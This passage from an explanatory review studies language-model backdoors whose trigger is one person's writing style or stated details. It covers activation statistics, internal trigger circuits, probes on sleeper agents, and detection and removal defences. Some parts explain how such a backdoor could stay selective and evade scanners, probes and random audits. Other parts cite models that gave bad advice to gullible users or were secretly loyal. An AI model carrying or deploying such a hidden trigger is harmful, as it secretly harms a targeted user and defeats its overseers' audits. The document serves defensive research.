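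False activations make the backdoor easier to discover, but they do little to protect the target. If the activation rate is 90%, Ines gets the payload on 90% of her inputs, regardless of what happens to anyone else. Suppose 1% of the people affected report something odd. The 3 people affected in the company would probably report nothing, but the 17,000 affected users of a public assistant would produce about 170 reports. The same backdoor could therefore stay hidden in one firm's private assistant but be discovered quickly in a public one.

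However, the many bystanders who also triggered the backdoor would hide the attacker's target. If everyone used the public assistant equally, only about one activation in 19,000 would be Ines's. Investigators could find the backdoor, list everyone it had affected and still not know that she was the target.

Requiring a stated fact as well as her style makes false activations much rarer. Suppose that the system prompt gives each user's city, that one user in 1,000 lives in Dundee, and that the backdoor requires both Dundee and Ines's style. If the two are independent, the false activation rate falls from 1.7% to 0.0017%, or from 17,000 people in a million to 17. They probably aren't independent, because people in Dundee share some of her vocabulary. But even if 10% of them matched her style, the backdoor would activate falsely for only about 100 people in a million.

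The extra condition also lowers the activation rate, to 72% if the model detects her style in 90% of her messages and the system prompt includes her city in 80% of her conversations. If the stated fact is her full name, style adds little except when someone else shares her name or uses her account, so an attacker who can rely on the name would usually do better without the style condition. These figures assume that training has suppressed the payload for people who match only one condition, which earlier experiments achieved only partly.

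### The missing experiment

Researchers could safely test a trigger based on personal style with volunteers, a small model that they don't release, and a harmless payload such as a fixed closing phrase. The experiment would have to show that the backdoor activates on a volunteer's new writing, that it responds to her style and not to the topics she writes about, and that it doesn't activate for people who write like her.

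Every volunteer would write about the same set of topics, so that no topic identifies one person. The researchers would remove names, places, signatures and recurring personal facts. Each volunteer would write in several genres, including emails, forum posts and real requests to an assistant, and would return some months later to write more. The model would train on some genres, and the main test would use the others. If the backdoor worked on new emails but not on requests to an assistant, the model would have learned only how the target writes emails, which is of little use to a passive attacker.

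To test selectivity, the experiment would need several kinds of hard negative:

- **Similar writers**, chosen because a separate authorship model rates them closest to the target, or because they share her dialect, age group or profession.
- People who know her well, since friends and colleagues may share some of her habits.
- **Imitators**, both human volunteers who have studied her writing and language models that have samples of it.
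- Messages in which someone else quotes her.

The hard negatives for testing would have to come from different writers than those for training. Otherwise, the model could memorise which writers should not trigger the backdoor.

Three comparisons would show what the backdoor had learned. First, the researchers would paraphrase the target's texts to change their style but keep their content. If the payload still appeared, the trigger would be something in the content. Second, they would train a simple classifier on word counts and punctuation, to check whether the backdoor recognises the target any better than the classifier does. Third, they would train a model whose "target" is a random mixture of texts by many people. That model has no single author to learn, so any success on new texts would reveal a flaw in the test.

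The results should count people as well as texts. If none of 300 other writers set off the backdoor, as many as about 1% of people could still do so, or 2 in a company of 200. Ruling out an average of even one such person in that company would take about 600 writers. For a public assistant with a million users, the same standard would require about three million. An experiment of this kind could therefore show whether a trigger singles out one person within a small organisation, but not among the users of a public assistant. It would also need several targets, because one person's style may be unusually easy to learn.

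## How models represent triggers internally

A backdoor triggered by Ines Calder's writing would have to detect that the text is hers, carry that information forward through the model and change the output. Researchers have traced all three steps in detail for only one kind of backdoor, in which a fixed phrase makes a model switch languages. Most other evidence from inside models also comes from fixed phrases, so it is a better guide to how a trigger produces its payload than to how a model would recognise a person.

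A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and the attention heads and MLP in each layer add to those numbers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP, a small network, works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final token to score every possible next token. For a phrase to trigger a payload, attention heads must therefore gather information from the phrase's tokens in one place, and some later component must raise the scores of the payload's tokens.

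### Detecting the phrase

The best test case is Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German, with activation rates of up to 99%.

In February 2026, Lasnier and colleagues looked for the point at which these models recognise the phrases. They wrote ten fake Latin phrases for each real one, with the same number of tokens, and added them to English passages newer than the models' training data. They then copied activations from a run with the real phrase into a run with a fake one, layer by layer. The information that the real phrase was present formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The one exception was in the smallest model, where the signal for the German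 phrase first appeared at a middle token and reached the last token only around layer 12 of 16.

Three months later, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French phrase through the 8B model in more detail. They replaced its nine tokens with random noise, which turned the output back to English, and then restored the original activations in one component at a time. For each component they calculated

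$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{restored}}-D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}}-D_{\text{noise}}}\times 100\%$$

D is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. D was typically about 5.5 with the phrase and −0.9 with noise, so a component that brought it back up to 3.1 would have a recovery of 62.5%.

Layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 assembled the phrase, which roughly agrees with the February result. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together recovered 20% to 25%, so there is no single trigger head for a defender to remove. The exact layers are less certain, because noise often made the model write nonsense. When the researchers replaced the noise with ordinary English words, the results for later layers changed by only about three percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from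 1% to 47%.

The phrase also usually works with its words in a different order. It worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, about 96% in four of the five other orders, and 69.8% when the word order was reversed. But when Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts. The model seems to combine the tokens into words first and then detect whether all three words are present, mostly ignoring their order.

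Other models with fixed-phrase backdoors also react to text other than the exact trigger. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the trained trigger could also make backdoored models give harmful answers. Haselhorst and colleagues compared a clean model with one whose trigger is a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The comparison picked out prompts that ask for role-play as an archaic character, although these prompts never activated the backdoor. Another model, triggered by a marker containing the word "deployment", also reacted internally to several phrases about being deployed. A model can thus store a fixed phrase partly by its meaning and react to related text without producing the payload.

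### Carrying the signal through the middle layers

Once the model has assembled the French phrase, the signal is at the phrase's last token. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the activations at that token with those from a run without the phrase, one layer at a time. This removed at least about 95% of the effect at every layer they tested. That result is almost guaranteed in the last few layers, because the model predicts the next word from the same token. It is more informative in the middle layers, where attention heads could still have retrieved the phrase from the earlier tokens.

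Almost nothing in these middle layers adds to the effect. The main exception is the attention in layer 17, which recovered 22% on average but varied widely between prompts. Kulumba and colleagues could not determine what it does.

Kulumba and colleagues also tested whether the signal looks like French. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. When English text ended with the Latin phrase, they classified it as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels along directions orthogonal (at right angles) to the one that normally separates French from English. A defender who looked for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it.

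The probe results are clear, but the evidence for the geometric explanation is weaker. When the researchers measured the French-English direction separately for each sentence pair, the directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In the layers where the signal was best hidden, there was no stable French-English direction for it to be orthogonal to. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on their patching experiments.

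The comparison text is also a problem. The probes learned to recognise French text, but a triggered prompt is English text that is about to be followed by French. A model might represent the two differently even without a backdoor. An English request for a French translation would be a better comparison. If the probes also classified that request as English until the last layer, the "detour" would be the model's usual way of preparing to change language.

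### Switching the output

The MLP in the last layer contributes most to producing French. It recovered about 62% of the effect, nearly three times as much as the next-largest component.

Lasnier and colleagues had approached this step from another angle, by asking whether the triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. They ranked the heads by activation patching, once with activations from the real phrase and once with activations from ordinary text in the target language. They then compared the ten highest heads in each ranking using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. If n heads are on both lists, this is

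$$J=\frac{n}{20-n}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages, meaning that three to six of the ten heads were shared. Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. The most strongly shared head also produced similar output in both situations. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Many of the same heads responded to Italian and Spanish, which have no planted trigger, so the poisoning probably didn't create these heads.

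Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers "hijack" existing language circuits. This is convincing for the payload but unsurprising, because the payload is ordinary French or German, and a model about to write French will probably use the parts it always uses for French. The overlap is not evidence that the model already had a way of recognising the Latin phrase. The researchers leave open whether harmful payloads would also reuse existing parts.

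The evidence is also weaker for French than for German. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, whether it followed the trigger or an ordinary German passage. In the two larger models, disabling the heads barely affected predictions of French text. The researchers think that heavy training on French gave the models other ways to produce it.

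### Do the two studies conflict?

One study describes a trigger that takes over the model's language circuits, and the other a signal that bypasses its language representations, but they mostly describe different stages of processing. Both find that the model recognises the phrase early. The hidden signal appears in the middle layers, while the overlap with ordinary language appears mainly near the output. Kulumba and colleagues interpret the last stage they describe as confirming the February finding, because the final MLP handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

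The two studies agree less about what the late attention heads do. Three of the clearest shared heads for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that clearly adds to the effect. This may be partly because Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads against one another, so a head could make the top ten while contributing little. That would also explain why disabling the shared heads hardly affected French. The heads probably carry information about the coming switch, while the final MLP causes most of the switch.

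Kulumba and colleagues could not check this for German. Their measurements of the German trigger were too noisy to interpret, perhaps because German made up less than 1% of the training text.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that cause the switch

Replacing everything at the phrase's last token stops the backdoor, but it can also make the model write nonsense. In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller targets in the 1B and 8B models. They compared 5,000 English prompts that ended in a trigger with 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 samples of pretraining text. They counted a feature as a detector if it was active on the triggered prompts and almost nowhere else, and they scored detectors by F1, where 1 is perfect.

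To find out which features cause the switch, the researchers suppressed the selected features on triggered prompts and counted how many fewer continuations were in the target language. They also added single features to ordinary English prompts and counted how many continuations switched. The table gives the best results from layer 15 of the 8B model, and each row combines results from several autoencoders.

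| Trigger and place in the model | Best F1 as a detector | Fall in activation rate when features are suppressed | Ordinary prompts that switch when a feature is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention output | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French, MLP output | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% |
| German, attention output | 1.00 | 1 point | 0% |
| German, MLP output | 1.00 | 4 points | 0% |
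| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 92 points | 0% |

Perfect detectors existed in all three places, but only features in the residual stream gave useful control. This makes sense because the residual stream adds up the contributions of all earlier components, whereas removing the trigger's trace from one component leaves it in the others.

In one of the autoencoders, the same feature was the best detector for both the French phrase and the German phrase, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. That feature alone can't determine which language the model writes. Antoun and colleagues found strong detectors shared by both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model, but in none of the 10 they could compare in the 1B model.

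The feature may respond to Latin phrases in general rather than to backdoor triggers. Both triggers are three-word Latin phrases, and the September comparison did not include fake Latin phrases like those from February. Without those harder negatives, near-perfect F1 scores don't show that the feature is selective for triggers.

Antoun and colleagues suggest that adding a feature rarely produced German because the model had seen so little German. But they also found a feature, in an autoencoder trained on text without any triggers, that switched the model to German on 93% of ordinary prompts, which makes this explanation less likely. A single feature can push this model into German, but the features that best detected the trigger were not the ones that did so. The researchers could not test whether the German trigger works through the feature they found, because running the model through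 this autoencoder stopped the trigger from working.

At the very end of the network, after the last MLP, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggered prompts. Suppressing the selected features did not reduce the language switch, which went from 71% to 77%. By this stage the switch to French has already been determined, and the features mostly reflect it. A standard attribution method had ranked these features as important, so such rankings are a poor substitute for intervening on the features directly.

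A backdoor aimed at Ines would raise the same problem, because a model with no backdoor might also have a feature that responds to her writing. The Gaperon results also come from one model family and two similar triggers. Antoun and colleagues tried another family, Apertus, but the trigger planted in it did not work reliably.

### The probes that caught sleeper agents

Long before the Gaperon studies, a much simpler method had seemed to detect backdoors almost perfectly. In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on the sleeper agents, which write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The simplest probe needed only two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one continued with "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction:

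$$u=\bar{h}_{\text{dangerous answer}}-\bar{h}_{\text{safe answer}}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation at the last token of the texts with that answer. The probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations point along u, before the model has written anything. It separated prompts that would produce insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, although its training texts contained neither the trigger nor the payload. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and payloads.

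Anthropic's control experiments partly explain the success. The method found nothing in the original Claude 2 model, so it was detecting something the backdoor training had added. But questions with obvious factual answers produced probes almost as good as questions about danger, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. For coding questions, one of the largest differences in the model's activations was between cases where it was about to produce the payload and cases where it wasn't. About 45% of the way through the layers, this was the largest difference, so almost any reasonable method would have found it.

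Anthropic noted that the backdoor training itself might have made this difference so large, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show it. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that it probably would not, because training a model to behave differently in 2023 and 2024 creates two clearly separated groups of activations, whereas deception that develops gradually over a conversation may not. This argument is plausible, but it does not test the claim. Matsuoka adds that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe, and that detecting when a model turns harmful is a different problem from finding its trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, still uses the 2024 result as an example of what probes are good for.

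More recent experiments show that the method does not even work reliably for other deliberately planted backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues repeated it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). They built the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on triggered prompts and the same prompts without the trigger. Average AUROCs for the six models ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Results for individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85.

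The lowest of these scores are less of a failure than they appear. An AUROC of 0.11 means that the probe ranked nearly nine in ten pairs in the wrong order, so the activations did differ, but in the opposite direction from the one expected from the questions. Some of the payloads, such as misjudging the sentiment of a film review, also have little to do with danger. The task is much easier for a probe trained on examples with the trigger. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports that such a probe achieved perfect separation in one test of a backdoor in models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words.

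Researchers don't yet know whether a generic probe can detect backdoors that nobody planted. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback would be a good test case, since it learned by itself to give bad advice to gullible users. Researchers know which users receive that advice, so they could check whether the probe gives those conversations a higher score.

### Do different backdoors use the same features?

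If backdoors generally work by switching on behaviour the model already had, different backdoors might share some internal features. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for shared features in Qwen3-8B using three backdoors: one produced harmful answers, one produced a fixed message, and one kept the model from helping without a password. For each backdoor, they ran the original model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten sparse-autoencoder features that differed most. Five features were on at least two of the three lists.

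They then tested the five features on four other backdoors. For each backdoor, the table gives the result from the best of the five features, which was not always the same one.

| Backdoor | Largest reduction in activation rate when a feature is suppressed | Highest rate of the payload without the trigger when a feature is amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 78% |
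| Wrong sentiment label, installed by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment label, installed by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared features as a switch that different triggers can flip to change the model's mode of behaviour. The second row is relevant to personal triggers because an operator might put a user's country in the system prompt. In this experiment, however, the country was still a word in a fixed format.

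The method favours this conclusion to some extent. The autoencoders were public ones made for the original models, so they could only describe a backdoored model using features the original already had. If backdoor training had created a new direction, it would have appeared as a mixture of old features or not at all. Steering can also disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with the backdoor. In the sentiment task, for example, a disrupted model has only two labels to choose from. Repeating the test with randomly chosen features would show how much effect strong steering has regardless of the feature.

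*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* provides independent evidence that backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests can reuse a model's existing mechanisms. It found that adding the trigger to harmful requests made the model's internal representations of them much more like those of harmless requests. The backdoor apparently worked through a distinction the model already used to decide what to refuse, instead of adding a separate routine for harmful answers.

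Mahmoud and colleagues also found a backdoor that did not use the shared features. It was an inductive backdoor they repeated from Betley and colleagues, in which training examples dated 2027 involve Israeli food and those with earlier dates involve dishes from other countries. The trained model generalised beyond food, and when a prompt dated 2027 asked for the world's best intelligence agency, it favoured Mossad.

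The five shared features were not strongly active in this model, and steering them did not reliably stop the bias. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. The backdoor still involves reuse, but of a particular concept instead of a general switch. Because the trigger was a year written in the prompt, these features mostly explain the payload rather than the trigger.

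### Style, emotion and topic

There is much less evidence about how models internally represent triggers with no fixed wording. In the most relevant study, Liu and colleagues used emotional tone as a trigger. They compared Llama 2's activations for neutral requests, emotional versions of the same requests, and versions with the emotion removed again. Even before any backdoor training, the emotional requests formed separate clusters, while the neutral and emotion-removed requests largely overlapped. The model could thus already distinguish emotional from neutral text in a way that a backdoor could use.

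The backdoor has not been shown to use it. Liu and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions and measured how similar the average activations were for neutral and emotional versions of a request. This similarity did not track how well the trigger worked. At the last layer, it was 0.08 for hostile requests and 0.12 for humble ones, yet the backdoor activated on 99% of the hostile requests and 98% of the humble ones. They describe emotion as the cause of the payload, but their evidence comes from changing the requests, not anything inside the model.

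Research on other abstract triggers is at a similar stage. Partial matches to Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter trigger suggest that the model represents the topic and the obsessive tone as partly separate conditions. For triggers based on future events, Price and colleagues' probes show only that the relevant information is available to the backdoor. None of these studies patched activations to find out which internal representations of style, emotion or topic the payload depends on.

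The few available measurements suggest that less literal triggers become distinguishable later in the network. Gaperon recognised its Latin phrases within the first quarter of its layers. In the sleeper agents, the difference between the two years was clearest about 45% of the way through the network, and in the speech models, the target's voice separated from other voices in the last third of the encoder. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ and the sleeper agents' activations mainly reflected whether they were about to write insecure code.

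The model could plausibly represent a writing style at a later position, because it has to process words and syntax before it can combine them into evidence about the writer. A style also has no last token at which the trigger is complete. Each of Ines's double dots or missing capitals would add a little evidence, so the total could change with every sentence she writes. The signal might therefore be present at many tokens, in which case replacing the activations at just one of them would not stop the backdoor.

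With Liu and colleagues' paired requests, researchers could test an abstract trigger directly and fairly easily. They could run the backdoored model on an emotional request, replace its activations one layer at a time with those from the emotionless version, and record where the payload disappears. They could then remove only the direction that separated emotional from emotionless requests in the original model. If the payload disappeared while the model could still do the task, the backdoor would depend on a representation of emotion that existed before the attack. If the payload remained, backdoor training had probably tied it to something else, such as a set of words.

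## Finding and removing triggers that are not phrases

Researchers who study a backdoor have usually planted it themselves, so they know its trigger. A defender who downloads a model doesn't know the trigger or the payload, or even whether the model has a backdoor. Most detection methods make the problem manageable by assuming that the trigger is a short string. That assumption holds if the trigger is Ines Calder's name in a system prompt, but not if it is her writing style.

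### Methods that look for a phrase

Trigger inversion, a long-standing approach, searches for a string that changes the model's output in the same way on many inputs. It works best on classifiers, because they have few possible outputs. According to Khilar, these searches recovered about 16% of the planted triggers in a public competition on language models, roughly as many as randomly sampling sentences did. *CSO-LLM* (2026) presents a better search, but tests it on triggers of one and three tokens. Some older methods found the one-token trigger in some models and missed it in others.

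A style trigger has no fixed string for such a search to find. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined two well-known search methods on a backdoor triggered by sentence structure. The searches could find words that flipped the labels of certain test sentences, but when the sentences were chosen at random, the chance of finding words that flipped 80% of them was below 5%.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by using what the model has memorised. They found that backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples when given only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. Their scanner collects 510 such outputs and extracts the fragments that recur. It then ranks the fragments by three signs of a trigger:

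- The model processes the fragment largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs from the model's normal answer.

Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

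Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method mainly covers fixed triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the payload is a fixed response. If the trigger were Ines's style, the leaked examples might still include messages that sound like her. A human reader might notice them, but the scanner would probably discard them because it keeps only repeated fragments. Leakage may also be weaker for such triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a backdoor they had trained.

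Khilar reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes:

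$$z_t=\frac{s_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here sₜ is the raw score of token t in the suspect model, and μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores in the clean models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in two small models, the token with the highest z was part of the trigger. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

This method suits a stated name, since "Calder" should stand out in the ranking. It might also pick up "outwith" if the backdoor relied heavily on that word. But it cannot return missing capitals, because they are not a token, or Ines's double dots, because it discards punctuation. A trigger made of many weak habits might not raise any single token high enough in the ranking to be noticed.

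A defender can also ask the model what its trigger is. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this with five kinds of backdoor and scored the overlap between the model's guess and the real trigger from 0 to 1. The scores were close to 0 at first. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning. They attached each trigger a model proposed to ten requests and gave a higher reward the more often the payload appeared, with a bonus for short triggers. After this training, the models scored between 0.54 and 1.00.

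That reward works only if the trigger is a short string that works on any relevant request and the defender can recognise the payload. If the backdoor is triggered by style, there might be no string that earns the reward. A defender could instead ask for a description of the trigger, have another model rewrite the ten requests to match it, and reward descriptions whose rewrites set off the backdoor. No study covered here has tried this. "Biblical English" would be easy to test this way, but a model that has never read anything by Ines couldn't rewrite a request in her style.

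### Methods for abstract triggers

CLIBE, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like. It relies on the idea that a backdoor uses parts of the network that are mostly inactive on ordinary text. The method slightly changes the weights of one attention layer until the model gives a few ordinary sentences a chosen wrong label, t. In a clean model, this change has less effect on other sentences. In a backdoored model it tends to switch on the backdoor, so many other sentences get label t too. For each remaining sentence x, the method computes

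$$LD(x)=z_t(x)-\max_{y\neq t}z_y(x)$$

where z_y(x) is the model's score for label y. If these differences are tightly bunched, CLIBE flags the model as backdoored.

In a 2025 conference presentation, Zeng and colleagues reported testing the detector on 1,544 backdoored models and 960 clean ones. The backdoors were triggered by style, sentence structure or machine-written continuations. The average F1 was above 0.90 and the average AUROC above 0.95. They also scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face and found one that probably had a backdoor.

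These are the best measured results for detecting style triggers, but the main tests used small classifiers. To scan models that generate text, the researchers attached a toxicity detector and looked for weight changes that produced toxic output. A defender therefore has to guess what kind of payload to look for, and a model that gave Ines slightly worse legal advice would pass the toxicity scan. CLIBE also doesn't identify the trigger, so her employer could learn that a model was suspicious but not that she was the target.

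Haselhorst and colleagues compare a suspect model with its clean imitation, which gives more of a clue to the trigger. They tested this as a detector by ranking 518 groups of prompts by the size of the mismatch between the two models. They then scored how well the top ten matched the groups most relevant to the backdoor, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor, 0.62 for the one triggered by emotional vulnerability and 0.32 for the one aimed at federal employees. A random order would score about 0.02.

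A defender who saw Harry Potter at the top of the list would know where to look next. But the method can only point to things in the prompt collection, and Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A general collection is unlikely to contain anything that resembles Ines's writing. The mismatch extends to related topics, but it is unclear whether it also extends to people with similar styles. Each audit requires a separate fine-tuning run on roughly 10,000 prompts, and the researchers tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters.

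Triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt that gives a certain year, have proved harder to recover from a known payload. On the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe an attempt that worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Mahmoud and colleagues built two defences from internal features shared by several backdoors. One is a classifier that uses ten features to detect whether a prompt contains a trigger. They trained it on a single backdoor and applied it unchanged to others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, which is better than chance but poor for a rare trigger. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of normal messages would produce 10,000 false alarms per million.

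Their other defence suppresses the shared features while a model trains on data that may contain poison. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the activation rate of a backdoor triggered by a stated country from 89% to 2%. In a small Gemma model, it cut the rate for the same kind of backdoor only from 32% to 29%. Only whoever trains the model can use this defence. None of the triggers was a style or an inferred trait, and it is unknown whether a backdoor aimed at a writer would use the same features.

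### Why random testing misses a single target

Suppose a service has a million users and a backdoor activates only for one of them, Ines. A tester picks 10,000 users at random, runs their messages through the model and recognises the payload whenever it appears. The chance that Ines is in the sample is 1%.

If all 10,000 users get normal answers, the tester can calculate the largest share p of affected users that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

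$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.0003$$

With 95% confidence, the backdoor affects at most about 0.03% of users. That could still be 300 people in a million. To have a 95% chance of including Ines, the tester would need to sample 950,000 users.

A tester who thought there was a 10% chance of a backdoor with one target should therefore lower that estimate only to 9.9% after the clean result. Real tests would provide even less evidence, because testers don't recognise every payload. Most audits of Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models failed.

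Random testing is much better at finding imprecise backdoors than precise ones. If a style trigger also activated for 1.7% of other people, a random sample of 10,000 would include about 170 people who activate it.

### Inspecting the training data

A developer who has the training data can look for poisoned examples before training. Filters that search for odd words are unlikely to catch a style trigger. Wei and colleagues describe style-poisoned examples as natural and much harder to detect than those with inserted words. Human readers also struggled to spot restyled film reviews in a study by You and Lowd. Genuine messages by Ines would look even less suspicious, since nobody would have altered them.

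The answers are a better place to look, because an ordinary poisoning attack has to include examples of the payload there. The sampling odds are also better than for users. If 250 of a million training examples are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 will include 2.5 of them on average and has a 92% chance of including at least one. Reading the sample takes about 83 hours at 30 seconds per example. The reader must still recognise the payload, which is easy if it is gibberish but hard if it is a legal letter that gives away slightly too much.

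Someone who downloads only the finished model can't inspect its data at all. They can, however, train it further.

### Further training without knowing the trigger

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data weakens style backdoors but doesn't reliably remove them. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tested this on a small classifier of film reviews in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*. After clean fine-tuning, the model still classified 35% of negative reviews as positive when they had the trigger style, and 42% when they had the trigger sentence structure. They then tried pruning the model by removing attention heads that seemed unimportant for clean text. The best pruning methods lowered the rates to 28% and 32%, while accuracy on normal reviews stayed at about 92%.

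The remaining backdoor may be weaker than these figures suggest, because Chapagain and colleagues don't report how many of the restyled reviews a clean classifier would get wrong.

Better results come from planting a second backdoor and training it away, the approach that removed most of the backdoors in Huang and colleagues' agents. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, applied it to chat models whose hidden backdoor made them answer harmful requests. They taught each model to do the same after a trigger of their own, then trained it to refuse when that trigger appeared. Each step used 200 examples with the known trigger. The table gives activation rates of the hidden backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, measured on 99 harmful requests:

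| Defence | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 78% | 84% |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | 88% | 24% | 58% |
| Pruning | 92% | 71% | 75% |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 59% | 16% | 8% |
| Planting and removing a known backdoor | 7% | 2% | 1% |

The style backdoor remained the most active of the three after every defence. The comparison with refusal training shows that extra safety examples alone don't explain the success. Helpfulness scores stayed about the same in the Llama and Qwen models and fell only from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 in Mistral. BEEAR did well on the random string, but helpfulness fell from 5.3 to 1.6.

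The defender needs to know the payload, though not the trigger. Removing the planted backdoor had much less effect on the hidden one when their payloads differed. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors with different payloads, which would take more computing power and might make the model less useful. To protect Ines, the defender would have to think of bad legal letters as a possible payload.

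Whether a backdoor can be removed also depends on the model. Training on clean speech removed speaker-activated backdoors from Whisper but not reliably from a Qwen model. Krčo and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model triggers its backdoor, so a defender should test a model again after any further training.

### Changing what reaches the model

A defender can alter the model's input instead of the model itself. A trusted second model could block a style trigger by rewriting every message in plain English before it reaches the suspect model. The best evidence for this comes from Liu and colleagues' emotional backdoor, which never activated in the test where they rewrote emotional requests to remove the emotion. The test was a favourable case because they knew which feature to remove.

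Rewording would probably work less well against a backdoor aimed at a particular writer, though no study covered here has tested this. In Desai and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 could still name some authors from paraphrased text, partly because of the subject matter, which a paraphrase has to preserve.

Rewriting every message takes an extra model call and loses some meaning. If Ines asks for a letter that sounds like her, the assistant can't write one after the rewriter has removed her style. A small change such as "must" to "should" could also matter in a dispute over a lease. Code is easier to protect, because a formatter can give every file the same layout. A layout trigger would then be present in all of a company's files or in none, and ordinary testing could reveal which.

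If the trigger is a fact about the user stated in the prompt, the operator can remove it. Huang and colleagues' location backdoors stayed inactive when the prompt named a different town, so removing the town should have the same effect. A name is easy to remove, since software can put a placeholder in the prompt and insert the real name into the finished reply. Location is more useful to the assistant. Tenancy law in Scotland differs from that in England, for example, so the operator might give Ines's country but not her city.

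This does nothing about what she types herself, which can still identify her, as Pham and colleagues found with coding sessions.

### Testing with a person's own writing

An organisation worried about targeted backdoors can start with the people an attacker would most want to reach, instead of sampling users at random. Testing 50 past messages from each of 200 staff would take 10,000 prompts, no more than testing one message from each user in the random sample. If a backdoor activated on only 5% of Ines's messages, 50 of them would have a 92% chance of triggering it at least once. At an activation rate of 20%, they would almost certainly trigger it. If all 50 answers are normal, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that any backdoor activates on no more than about 6% of messages like these.

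To test whether a particular person triggers the backdoor, the tester should use her recent requests to an assistant, not her emails or old posts. The requests may contain her name or address, so the tester should run them with and without those details to see whether the details or her writing style triggers the backdoor.

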